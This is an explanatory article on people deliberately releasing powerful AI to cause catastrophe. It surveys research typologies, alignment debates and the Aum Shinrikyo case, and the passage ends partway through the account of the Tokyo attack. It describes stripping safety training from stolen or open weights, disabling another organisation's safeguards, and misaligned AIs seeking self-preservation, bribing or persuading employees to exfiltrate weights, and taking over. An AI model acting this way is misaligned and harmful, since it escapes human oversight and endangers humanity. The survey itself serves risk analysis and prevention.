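# Deliberate release of a powerful AI by people who want a catastrophe

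## What is the deliberate release of a powerful AI, and where does the idea come from?

Most research on how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe is about accidents, in which a system that developers meant to be useful does terrible harm. A smaller body of work is about people who want a catastrophe. Suppose a sect of a few dozen people, one of them a good programmer, believes that the world must end soon and that they have a duty to help. The sect obtains an AI nearly as capable as the best on the market, undoes the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, tells it to bring down as much of human society as it can, and lets it run with no way to stop it.

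A deliberate release means knowingly setting an advanced AI to act outside anyone's effective control, with the aim of causing a catastrophe or in full acceptance of one. A company whose AI escapes through carelessness has not deliberately released it, because the company did not act knowingly. A terrorist who asks a chatbot for advice on a bomb and does the rest by hand is misusing the AI but not releasing it, because it never leaves the terrorist's control. The definition also covers people who do not want anyone to die but would still release an AI that they expected to kill most of humanity. The worst outcome is omnicide, the killing of all, or almost all, human beings.

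A release could begin in four ways. A group with enough money and skill could build a harmful AI itself. It could also steal an AI from the company that made it, download one that a developer has published and give it a destructive goal, or remove the safeguards around one that someone else runs.

### The technical terms

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, use tools and interact with its surroundings with relatively little human intervention. A program that takes an instruction and spends the day writing software, running it and fixing errors is an agent, while a chatbot that answers a question and waits for the next one is not much of one.

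The agent runs on a trained model, which consists of numbers called model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections inside the network, which training adjusts repeatedly. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and cannot take the copies back.

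Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that the model refuses harmful requests and behaves as its developer intends. Someone who has the weights can therefore, in principle, retrain the model for other purposes.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI's aims and conduct match what its developers intend or what is good for people. These two senses are usually compatible, but they conflict here, because an AI that faithfully did what a murderous developer intended would be aligned in the first sense but disastrous for people.

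Superintelligence, finally, means an AI smarter than human beings across the board. Much of the older literature on deliberate release takes one for granted.

The World Internet Conference reported in November 2026 that the strongest AI systems were moving from supplying information to carrying out tasks, and that some had matched or passed human performance on some kinds of work. Two months earlier, Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that AI could not yet cause doomsday. It would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, although some agents had already acted on their own in harmful ways. Axios relied partly on the *International AI Safety Report*, which dates from February and is already old by the standards of the field.

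### Torres's agent and tool

By 2016 scholars of human extinction had written a good deal about dangerous technologies but very little about who might use them. In *Agential Risks*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) used the term "agential risk" for the danger that comes from who might use a destructive technology, as distinct from what the technology can do. A catastrophe of this kind, such as an engineered pandemic, needs both an agent, meaning anything able to choose its own actions, and a tool, meaning any technology the agent could use for its ends.

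Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. The first has many technologies that could wipe out its inhabitants, but they are almost never violent. The second has only one such technology, but is populated by warmongers. The second world is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons.

The framework also separates terror from error according to what the agent intended, regardless of how bad the result is. Torres thinks that far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would cause one on purpose. A second essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), illustrates this with a hypothetical world of 10 billion people. In it, 500 people have a button that would destroy everything, and each has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody presses is 0.99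 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7 percent, so the world has a better than 99 percent chance of ending within the decade.

The same calculation applies to pressing the button on purpose, with different inputs. Nearly everyone has zero chance of doing so, so the total risk depends on the few who might and on how many of them have a button. If ten people with buttons each had a one-in-ten chance of pressing in a given decade, the chance of disaster that decade would be 65 percent. This assumes that the button always works. A released AI might fail, so the calculation is a poor forecast, but it shows why a small number of willing people could matter so much.

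### Who would press the button?

*Agential Risks* uses the "doomsday button" to work out who those people are. Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has access to one, and asks what sort of person would push it deliberately. If the button kills everyone, that person must not value their own survival and must want everyone else to die. A button that permanently ruined civilisation without killing everyone would attract a wider range of people, including some who wanted to hurt nobody.

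Most terrorists would not want human extinction. Nationalists, separatists, Marxists and anarchists want to change the world, so they need it to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland if humanity had died out. Suicide bombers usually give up their lives so that their group will survive. Torres applies the same reasoning to states, arguing that the North Korean government wants to hold territory and power and would lose both if humanity went extinct.

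The 2016 paper lists five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause a lasting catastrophe, though not always extinction: superintelligent machines, individuals with private grievances, violent environmentalists, religious terrorists and rogue states. The *Bulletin* essay adds some negative utilitarians, who prioritize reducing suffering over increasing happiness. Many people with such beliefs or grievances are harmless. Torres writes that the vast majority of environmental movements have been peaceful, and that even the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which believes the planet would be better off without us, rejects violence and coercion. As of 2016, no notable religious group had wanted both to die and to kill everyone else.

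Sorting real groups this way is harder than the test suggests, as Torres's own treatment of the Islamic State shows. The *Bulletin* essay presents it as a group that would not press the button, since total destruction would spoil its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. *Agential Risks*, published four months earlier, places it among apocalyptic movements that have advocated something close to omnicide. Both readings have some merit, because a movement can want to govern a territory this year and expect the world to end soon after. An outsider can't tell from its doctrine which of the two would decide its conduct.

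The list also has gaps. *The map of agents which may create x risks*, a post on the web forum LessWrong inspired by Torres's work, adds superpowers, corporations, and people who might build a doomsday weapon for blackmail. The blackmailers would hope never to use the weapon.

The first entry on Torres's list, a superintelligent machine, matters most for deliberate release. Torres counts such a machine as an agent because it would choose its own actions in pursuit of its own goals. Unlike a bomb, which is always a tool, a sufficiently capable AI would be a tool until its release and an agent afterward. Torres saw part of this, noting that programmers who built hostility into such a machine would themselves be an agential risk, even though the machine would be the immediate cause of the catastrophe.

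This loosens the two-part test. Somebody who presses a button that kills everyone must want everyone dead, or at least not mind, but somebody who releases an AI they cannot stop could cause extinction while intending only a limited massacre or to punish one hated country. Torres warns that terrorists could make this kind of error with nuclear and biological weapons, because they may misjudge how much is too much. The misjudgement would be even easier to make with an AI that goes on making decisions after its owner can no longer overrule it.

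### Four aims and what each asks of an AI

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) turned from motives to goals and distinguished four: killing a large portion of the human population, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. These goals vary largely independently of motive. A religious zealot and a radical ecologist could both want civilisation destroyed, and two members of one sect could disagree about whether anyone should survive.

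The typology covers destructive technology of every kind. Carried over to AI, it yields four quite different jobs.

An AI used for mass killing would only have to make one weapon or one attack succeed. It would not have to keep working afterward, and its owners might never need to release it, so this aim overlaps most with ordinary misuse.

To destroy civilisation, the AI would have to damage many systems at once and keep damaging them while people tried to make repairs. The collapse would also take away the electricity and data centres that the AI needs to run.

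An AI trying to bring about an apocalyptic war would have to deceive or provoke the governments that own the weapons, but it would not have to kill anyone itself. The outcome would then depend on people, and a single official who doubted the evidence might be enough to stop the war.

Causing extinction would require by far the most from an AI. It would have to reach people in bunkers and on remote islands, keep operating after the people who released it had died, and run without the workers who maintain its power supply and hardware. Evidence that an AI could help with the first job is therefore weak evidence that it could cause extinction.

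A person's aim also affects whether they would choose an AI. Torres argues in the *Bulletin* essay that a negative utilitarian trying to end suffering would want a weapon likely to kill everyone, because a partial success would leave more misery behind. Some eco-anarchists want civilisation to fall but humanity to survive, and they would avoid anything that might destroy the environment. An uncontrolled AI suits neither group especially well, because nobody could say beforehand where it would stop.

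### From malevolent design to unleashed agents

Torres's framework treats AI as one danger among several. The first sustained discussion of AI as the chosen means of causing a catastrophe, *Unethical Research* (Pistono and Yampolskiy, 2016), appeared in the same year. Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote that hundreds of papers proposed ways to make a machine safe, but that they knew of none on how someone might design a malevolent one. They justified the paper by analogy with computer security, where researchers publish weaknesses so that others can fix them, and said they would withhold any details that could help an attacker.

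Pistono and Yampolskiy's main contribution was to treat intent as a separate problem. Safety research had concentrated on AIs that turn out harmful because of a design mistake, a badly chosen goal or failing hardware. They thought AIs made harmful on purpose could be a much more serious problem, and named eleven kinds of people and organisations that might try to build one. Most want something ordinary, such as military dominance, a monopoly or other people's money. Doomsday cults are the clear exception, and the list also includes people who hope to die by means of an AI. Pistono and Yampolskiy say the important question is how common such attempts would be, but a list of types cannot show this, and they offer no estimate.

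The idea reached a much larger audience in May 2023, some months after the chatbot ChatGPT had drawn wide public attention to AI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, published a blog post titled *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Bengio argues that brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle be as intelligent as people. A computer that learned as well as a person would soon do better, because it can copy itself, pool what its copies learn and read very quickly. He concludes that once researchers know the principles behind such a machine, somebody could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals, and it would be potentially rogue unless those goals reliably included human well-being.

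In a section headed "Genocidal Humans," Bengio writes that the fastest route to a rogue AI is for a person with the skills and the means to build one on purpose, with the explicit goal of destroying humanity or part of it. Rage, hatred, cults and psychotic episodes already lead to violence, but its scale has been limited because such conditions are fairly rare and individuals lack the means to harm everyone. If a recipe for a rogue AI were publicly available, the rarity of these conditions would be the only limit left. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge capital and expertise and destroy one city or region at a time. With an AI that understands ordinary language, the user could also simply state a goal instead of programming it.

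This added an argument that does not depend on alignment proving difficult. Even if researchers learned to build perfectly safe superintelligent machines, they would still have to stop everyone else from building unsafe ones, and Bengio says it is not clear how. The argument depends on the method being public and the hardware being within reach of many people, and Bengio does not consider in this passage how defenders with equally capable AI might respond. Bengio also wrote that the AI of the time was, fortunately, not powerful enough to carry out genocidal instructions.

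In the same year, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, devoted a section of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) to "Unleashing AI Agents". The section starts by distinguishing a hammer, which people use, from an agent, which acts in the world to pursue open-ended goals. It also cites an actual attempt, ChaosGPT, which was crude and harmless.

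Hendrycks and colleagues widened the idea in two ways. First, they argue that releasing a sufficiently advanced rogue AI could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to do harm, whereas earlier accounts described someone ordering an AI to destroy humanity. Second, besides people who want to hurt others, they discuss accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and without restrictions, and people who might come to believe that AIs deserve rights or autonomy. Most people with such views don't want anyone to be hurt, but someone could release an AI out of principle or affection, and the result might be the same.

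Hendrycks and colleagues are less careful than Torres about people who are plainly malicious. They give sociopaths and psychopaths, whom they put at around 3 percent of the population, as an example of sizable groups that may want to unleash AIs to cause harm. That figure is very little help in estimating how many people would deliberately release a powerful AI to cause a catastrophe. A person without a conscience still has ordinary reasons to go on living and so, like the Irish Republican Army, would not press the doomsday button.

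By 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* included a short passage on this possibility. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could design or instruct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to the system. They describe the more common concern as an AI that undermines control because of its own misalignment. They report significant uncertainty about how many people have such motives and whether those people could direct a future AI to act on them.

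## How does deliberate release differ from losing control by accident?

Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a severe loss of control: the AI must be capable enough to undermine human control, it must tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. In an accident, all three are met without anyone wanting the result. Someone who releases an AI deliberately can supply the harmful purpose and the opportunity, which leaves capability as the main obstacle.

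Loss of control usually means that an AI acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. Some researchers use the phrase for any AI that operates outside anyone's control, so deliberate release is one way of losing control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) sorts cases by whether the AI actively undermines human control and, if so, whether somebody designed or instructed it to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts human decisions to release highly autonomous AIs as a possible cause of lost control. It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that existing agents can pursue goals with considerable independence, and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Releasing such an agent counts as deliberate release only if the person intends or accepts a catastrophe.

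Evidence about accidental loss of control applies only partly to deliberate release. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could lead to a loss of control no human intended, including deception, self-preservation and the ability to replicate. It rates such a loss "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability. The systems it covers date from mid-2025 or earlier. Whether an AI would pick up a bad goal in training matters much less if somebody releases it on purpose, because a person can supply one. Its ability to copy itself to new computers and talk people into helping it still matters just as much.

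### Who meant to kill?

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to omnicide by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. They illustrate each branch of their decision tree with a fictional story.

An omnicide is unintentional if nobody intended to kill humanity. In the story for this branch, robots take over most jobs, win legal rights and come to outnumber human voters and customers. Farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for crops, and most of the remaining humans starve.

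When a catastrophe involves an intent to kill, Critch and Tsimerman ask whether states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself had that intent. In their story about states, governments automate their armies and program drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a line. One retaliation sets off another, and the war kills almost everyone. In their story about an institution, a robotics company at war with governments spreads a lethal disease. It keeps the vaccine to protect its own staff and to bargain with, but the bargaining fails. In their story about AI itself, a system built to run social media acquires a desire to survive, gets hold of a more capable AI and takes power with it.

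The story about individuals comes closest to deliberate release. Companies sell realistic simulations of the world, and some customers use them to commit imaginary atrocities and compete for shock value. They begin to joke about destroying humanity, and some come to seriously want it. Critch and Tsimerman give these people four motives: punishing humanity for evils such as genocide or environmental harm, giving AI a fresh start without humans, ending human suffering, and proving their own power by killing everyone. Several groups then use the simulations to rehearse an attack, training themselves and their AIs until they have removed the plan's points of failure. Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as a group that has openly favoured extinction, but that movement rejects violence. Critch and Tsimerman also offer no evidence that simulated killing would make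 real killing more attractive, so the story is more useful as an illustration of motives than as a forecast.

Two rules settle cases that seem to fit more than one branch. The first is to choose the earliest branch that fits, in this order: unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI. If a sect releases an AI in order to kill everyone and the AI then forms its own intention to kill, the case belongs under individuals. This assigns responsibility as most people would, but it obscures the AI's part in what happened.

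The other rule concerns people who meant to kill only some of humanity, such as a group that releases an AI to exterminate one nation. If almost everyone dies as a result, Critch and Tsimerman still call the omnicide intentional rather than accidental. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who shoots at one person and kills a bystander can still be guilty of murder.

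However, not every deliberate release involves intent to kill. If somebody freed an AI on principle, expecting mass death but not wanting it, Critch and Tsimerman's tree would classify the result as unintentional or as the AI's doing.

### Attack, spoiler and systemic harm

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, describe three ways a group or individual outside government could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation.

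In an existential attack, a group causes the disaster itself or provokes others into causing it. It might release an engineered disease, build a hostile superintelligence, or trick a nuclear state into starting a war. Each takes extraordinary skill. A group planning to build its own AI might need a huge data centre and exceptional programmers, although Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that nobody knows what a superintelligence would require. If one radicalised scientist with access to the right computers could build one, the main threat would come from insiders.

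An existential spoiler is an attack on whatever is holding back another danger. Kallenborn and Ackerman's shorter article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, gives the hypothetical example of an asteroid heading for Earth and a rocket about to push it off course. The leader of a spiritual group drives a truck full of explosives onto the launch pad. The bomb only half works, but repairs will take three weeks and the asteroid is due the next day, so an attack using only a truck and some fertiliser lets the asteroid kill everyone.

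Removing the safeguards around another organisation's AI is a spoiler attack, because it removes the protection against a danger that already exists. The organisation has already done the hard part by building an AI that would be disastrous if it ran free, so the saboteur only has to understand the safeguards well enough to disable them. Kallenborn and Ackerman think this takes more technical knowledge than bombing a summit, but they doubt that such knowledge would be unusual among terrorist groups or even lone attackers. Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that spoilers are "much more plausible" than direct attacks, but stressed that they work only if a danger already exists.

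That condition is less reassuring for AI than for asteroids. Asteroids large enough to end civilisation come very rarely, and a saboteur would have to act while one was on its way. A dangerous AI behind safeguards would always be there, so a saboteur could wait for a convenient moment. However, the AI's owners might notice the sabotage and restore the safeguards before it had done much harm.

In the third pathway, systemic harm, terrorists need not want to end the world. An attack might lead a government to ban research that would later have stopped a pandemic, or to spend its money and attention on terrorism while another danger grows. Kallenborn and Ackerman also imagine a state that sends a superintelligence after a terrorist group and hastily removes limits on what the AI can do. The terrorists would have provoked the disaster, but officials would have let the AI loose. Unless those officials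 were willing to accept a catastrophe to catch the terrorists, this would be a loss of control caused by recklessness.

### Does better alignment remove the danger?

A company that wants a safe superintelligence has to solve alignment, but someone who wants a catastrophe apparently does not. Kallenborn and Ackerman write that a terrorist "could simply ignore" the research on making AI safe and build an AI with no safeguards. Bengio relies on the same difference when he points out that safe designs would not stop other people from building unsafe ones.

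The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give a reason to doubt that the attacker's task is so easy. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI much better than humans at virtually all intellectual work. People cannot carry out a plan with an AGI they cannot control, so a catastrophe through misuse seems to require an AGI that is fairly well aligned with the person misusing it. A would-be dictator, for example, needs one that keeps following orders for as long as the dictatorship lasts.

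A group that wants everyone dead has no plans for afterwards, so it needs less obedience from an AI than a dictator does, and may need none. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough AGI would have a reason to take control from humans almost regardless of its goal. A doomsday group that believed this could release a badly aligned AGI with no instructions and wait.

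How reassuring this is depends on whether arbitrary goals really are so dangerous. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power, and that trying to overpower humanity has drawbacks as well as benefits. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for an AGI far superior to humans. They also think developers have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals, such as "maximize pleasure", which an AI could always pursue further. They describe their own view as credible rather than established. If Sharadin is right, a group that released an AI with a random goal might not cause a catastrophe. Even if he is wrong, the AI might take control but leave people alive.

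A group that wanted to be confident of the result would therefore have to give the AI a destructive goal that lasted without further correction. This is also an alignment problem, but an easier one than a responsible company faces, because the group does not care what else its AI damages. The company's AI has to pursue its goals without hurting people, even in the many situations the company did not foresee.

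Whether a well-aligned AI would refuse to help cause a catastrophe depends on whom it is aligned with, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the alignment target. An AI aligned only with its operator would do whatever the operator wanted, including murder, while one aligned with everybody whose interests matter morally would have good reason to refuse, since almost everybody would be a victim.

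An AI's refusal to help is most useful against someone who can only reach it through a service that its developer controls. Such a user has to trick the AI into helping, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that users have repeatedly done this with existing models. People who have the model weights can change the AI instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of cheap retraining can overwrite the behaviour that safety training produces, and that thieves who take the weights are effectively in the position of the original designers. The same methods that make a model follow a responsible developer's wishes would help the thieves make it follow theirs. It would take experiments to find out how reliably an altered model would carry out a long and violent plan.

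How much alignment research helps thus depends on the route. It helps a great deal against a saboteur who disables the safeguards around another organisation's AI, because an AI with no harmful aims would do little harm once free. Against a group that has the weights and can retrain the model, it helps only if the good behaviour is hard to remove. It doesn't help against a group that can build its own AI from scratch, and might make that group's work easier. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion on broader grounds. It argues that even an AI perfectly aligned to a fixed target can contribute to severe harm through its dealings with other systems and institutions, and it treats alignment as one form of risk control that needs political and institutional measures beside it.

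### One blackout with four possible causes

Suppose a company builds an AI to manage electricity grids. Later, a copy is running on computers nobody can trace, and a continent has been without power for months. The table lists four ways this could have happened.

| | People gave the AI its harmful goal | The harmful goal arose in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody meant to release it | A doomsday sect steals a copy, retrains it to destroy power grids and lets it run. The sect is responsible, and so is the company if it guarded the weights carelessly. Better protection of the weights would have helped. | An employee who thinks AIs should be free sends a copy out with no instructions, accepting that many people may die. It diverts electricity to its own computers. The employee is responsible for the release and the company for the flaw. A rule that no employee can copy the model alone would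 have helped, and so would better alignment. |
| Nobody meant to release it | An army orders the AI to practise attacking an enemy's grid on a test network. Somebody has left a connection to the internet open, and the AI attacks every grid it can reach. The army is responsible. A properly isolated network and a reliable way to stop the AI would have helped. | In training, the AI acquires the goal of securing as much electricity as it can for its own computers. It copies itself out of the company's reach. The company is responsible. Better alignment, testing before use and close monitoring would have helped. |

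The bottom-right case is the accident that most safety research tries to prevent, and the top-left case is the clearest example of deliberate release. Better alignment would have made little difference in the sect's case, because the sect undid the AI's alignment. In the employee's case, either precaution might have been enough, because a harmless AI could have been released without causing a blackout. If the employee sincerely believed the AI was harmless, the release would not have been fully deliberate, however careless it was.

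*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's research plan, similarly distinguishes misuse, in which a user means to do harm against the developer's wishes, from misalignment, in which the AI knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind separates the two because they need different defences. It addresses misuse mainly through restricted access and security, and misalignment mainly through better training, monitoring and limits on what the AI can do. It also notes that many real cases would combine the two.

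People living through the blackout would have trouble telling which of the four had happened. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies harm from AI agents by whether the operator was benign or malicious. It gives the example of a badly configured price-checking agent that sends a website millions of requests an hour and slows it for everyone else. The people running the website can see the traffic but not whose account is behind it. If investigators cannot find the owner, they cannot establish what the owner intended, and they may spend the first days of an emergency preparing for the wrong kind of opponent.

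### Cases that are partly deliberate

A group might release an AI for a limited purpose and cause far more harm than it intended. Kallenborn and Ackerman mention people who might release a superintelligence because they believe it shares their ideology and will put them in charge of the world. If they were wrong and the AI killed everyone, they would have caused an extinction they never wanted, since they needed living people to rule. Whether this was a deliberate release depends on what they knew. If they recognised a serious chance of catastrophe and went ahead anyway, they accepted it, but if they were certain that the AI would obey, they lost control of it by accident.

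Bengio gives a more innocent example, in which someone asks an AI to fix climate change. The AI designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle to the task and the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. This is a loss of control because the user did not intend those deaths. If the user had foreseen the virus and given the same instruction anyway, it would have begun a deliberate release, so the wording of a command is poor evidence of intent.

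A doomsday group could also cause its disaster early by mistake. Suppose it has prepared an AI for release on a date it considers sacred, but the AI gets onto the internet during a test a year earlier. In the table, this case would belong beside the careless army, since people supplied the goal but nobody meant to let the AI out. Critch and Tsimerman would presumably classify it as intentional omnicide by individuals, because the group built everything out of a wish to kill. Their classification seems more useful for prevention. It would be absurd to tell the group to isolate its test network, and Kallenborn and Ackerman expect terrorists to ignore safety standards anyway. The useful precaution is to stop the group from obtaining a dangerous AI, which would also prevent the release it had planned.

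An AI might also persuade people to free it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI with its own intent to kill, a social-media AI sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of another company. The employee is tempted by the money and afraid to refuse, so he hands over his company's more capable AI. Critch and Tsimerman classify the killing under AI rather than individuals because the employee did not want anyone to die. Google DeepMind's plan describes a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights. In that case, both the AI and the person would want the release, perhaps for different reasons.

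An employee who helps an AI escape could be anything from deceived to fully willing. If the AI tricks an employee into running a harmless-looking program, the employee has not released it deliberately. But an employee who is persuaded that the AI should be free, and lets it out knowing the danger, has released it deliberately, even though the idea came from the AI. Requiring a second employee to approve any transfer of the weights would help in both cases, since the AI would then have to trick or persuade two people. Alignment would help earlier, by making the AI less likely to try to escape.

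### Release and advice

In Google DeepMind's plan, misuse includes both asking an AI for help with another weapon, such as a disease, and retraining or deploying an AI to do harm. Statistics and policies on misuse may therefore cover both getting advice from an AI and releasing one, which require different abilities and fail in different ways.

A group that uses an AI as an adviser still has to do the physical work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that making a biological weapon takes laboratory experience and equipment that most people who would gain from an AI's advice lack. The members have to buy materials and keep the project secret, and any of them might lose their nerve or go to the police. If the AI runs on a company's servers, the company may notice the questions and close the account. After a release, the AI has to do the group's work itself or find people to do it, which is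 much harder than giving advice. But a change of heart or an arrest within the group would no longer stop the AI.

Critch and Tsimerman's story about individuals blurs this line. The AIs serve as advisers and training partners while the groups rehearse in simulations, then take part in the real attack. The story leaves open whether the groups could still call them off. If they could, the AIs were weapons under human command, and the omnicide was intentional but involved no release. A group could also cross the line gradually, first asking an AI for a plan, then letting it order supplies and hire helpers, and finally releasing it by giving it money and computers that no member can take back.

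## Would an apocalyptic movement release an AI?

Many religions teach that the present world will end and a better one will follow. In some versions, the old world is too corrupt to repair and must be destroyed before the new one can exist. Kallenborn and Ackerman call this belief "cathartic utopianism". They find it in extreme interpretations of most major religions, in new religious movements and in some groups that expect salvation from extraterrestrials.

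Expecting the end of the world almost never makes people violent. Torres cites a 2010 Pew Research Center poll in which 41 percent of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. In a 2012 Pew poll, 83 percent of people in Afghanistan and 68 percent in Turkey expected the Mahdi, Islam's messianic figure, to return in their lifetime. Those percentages amount to well over a hundred million people, and hardly any of them have tried to bring about the end of the world.

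Most of these believers are passive. They prepare themselves and leave the destruction to God or some other outside force. Members of an activist apocalyptic movement believe that the world is about to end and that they must help end it. Kallenborn and Ackerman regard only the activists as a danger to everyone else.

Many believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, so activists among them need a catastrophe with limits. Others accept that all physical life will end and trust that something immortal will outlast it, and activists who believe this could use anything destructive enough.

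### How Aum Shinrikyo came to want the end of the world

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the clearest case of an activist apocalyptic movement that obtained real weapons. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who interviewed former members, told the writer Lawrence Shainberg that groups on every continent embrace the idea of the end of the world, but that Aum actively sought to bring it about. *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2012 study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security, reconstructs the sect's weapons programmes partly from interviews with imprisoned members, some of whom were awaiting execution.

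Aum began by trying to prevent the apocalypse. Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist born Chizuo Matsumoto, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984. A year later he was calling himself a holy warrior on a mission to save the world. He taught that good spiritual work could avert the coming disaster if Aum trained at least 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns. According to Danzig and colleagues, Aum had 390 monks and nuns by the end of 1989, out of about 4,000 members. Well before then, with the target far out of reach, Asahara had shifted from talking about saving the world to talking about saving Aum. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the last step, from believing that only members would survive an inevitable apocalypse to believing that the sect should hasten the apocalypse with attacks.

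Lifton told Shainberg that Aum wanted to cleanse the world by destroying it, so that a pure people could start again. Asahara mixed Buddhism, Hinduism and Christianity, and described a vision in which the god Shiva commanded him to lead an army of the gods. He took phowa, a practice for freeing a dying person's consciousness, from Tibetan Buddhism and used it to justify murder. Under this doctrine, if the guru ordered a killing, the victim's time had come and death would lead to a better rebirth, so murdering strangers was an act of compassion. A Buddhist priest who worked with former members objected to Lifton that this was not Buddhism. Not everyone in Aum believed the doctrine in such stark terms, and most ordinary members knew nothing of the weapons or the plans for violence.

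Aum's doctrine justified crimes already committed at least as much as it caused new ones. In 1988 a member drowned by accident during training, and Aum's leaders secretly burned the body to avoid a scandal. When a friend of the dead man decided to leave, Asahara ordered several deputies to strangle him. Asahara preached only afterwards, in April 1989, that an enlightened person may kill someone with bad karma for that person's own good. That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Danzig and colleagues recount one leader's later testimony that Asahara always assigned a crime to several people at once. Each watched the others and assumed that somebody else would object if the act was wrong.

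Asahara also tried to take power legally, through the parliamentary election of February 1990. He had already decided to hasten Armageddon by then, and he reasoned that a defeat would be a sign from heaven to go ahead. Aum ran 25 candidates and spent about $7 million, but none won. Asahara himself received 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. The result persuaded him that the public was not worth saving. Bleek sees the defeat as the trigger for the move to mass violence, but Asahara had framed the election so that either result would confirm his mission.

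### The weapons and the Tokyo attack

Aum had far more money than most violent groups. Monks and nuns handed over everything they owned, and followers paid thousands of dollars for a ritual in which they drank a vial of Asahara's blood. The sect bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and land in Australia, where it hoped to find uranium for nuclear weapons. Bleek reports that members also searched Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia for a way to build an earthquake machine.

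It also had scientists. Many recruits were young graduates who found Japanese corporate life empty, and Asahara promoted those who trained hardest. The small group behind the weapons included an astrophysics graduate, the physician Tomomasa Nakagawa, the chemist Masami Tsuchiya, and Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate research on viruses.

Endo's biological programme failed completely. Danzig and colleagues estimate that Aum brewed 450 metric tons of a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. In 1990 members sprayed some of it from trucks near American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. In 1992 members travelled to Congo to look for the Ebola virus, according to the World Religions and Spirituality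 Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE*. The following year Aum tried anthrax, apparently using a harmless vaccine strain, and again hurt no people.

Aum had more success with its chemical programme. It made sarin in the laboratory, although its mass-production factory never produced any. In June 1994 members released the gas in a residential district of the city of Matsumoto. The attack killed 8 people and injured 140, according to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a web page by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency.

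Lifton told Shainberg that Asahara originally wanted 70 tons of sarin, and that Aum planned to spray it over Tokyo from its helicopter in November 1995. Lifton thought this could have killed hundreds of thousands of people or even millions. The attack was meant to start a third world war that would lead to Armageddon. When Aum's leaders learned that the police were about to raid them, they improvised a smaller attack. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin in five subway cars during the morning rush hour. Corker's *Destroying the World to Save It*, a review of Lifton's book of the same name, quotes a passage that links the number of deaths to the gas's impurity.

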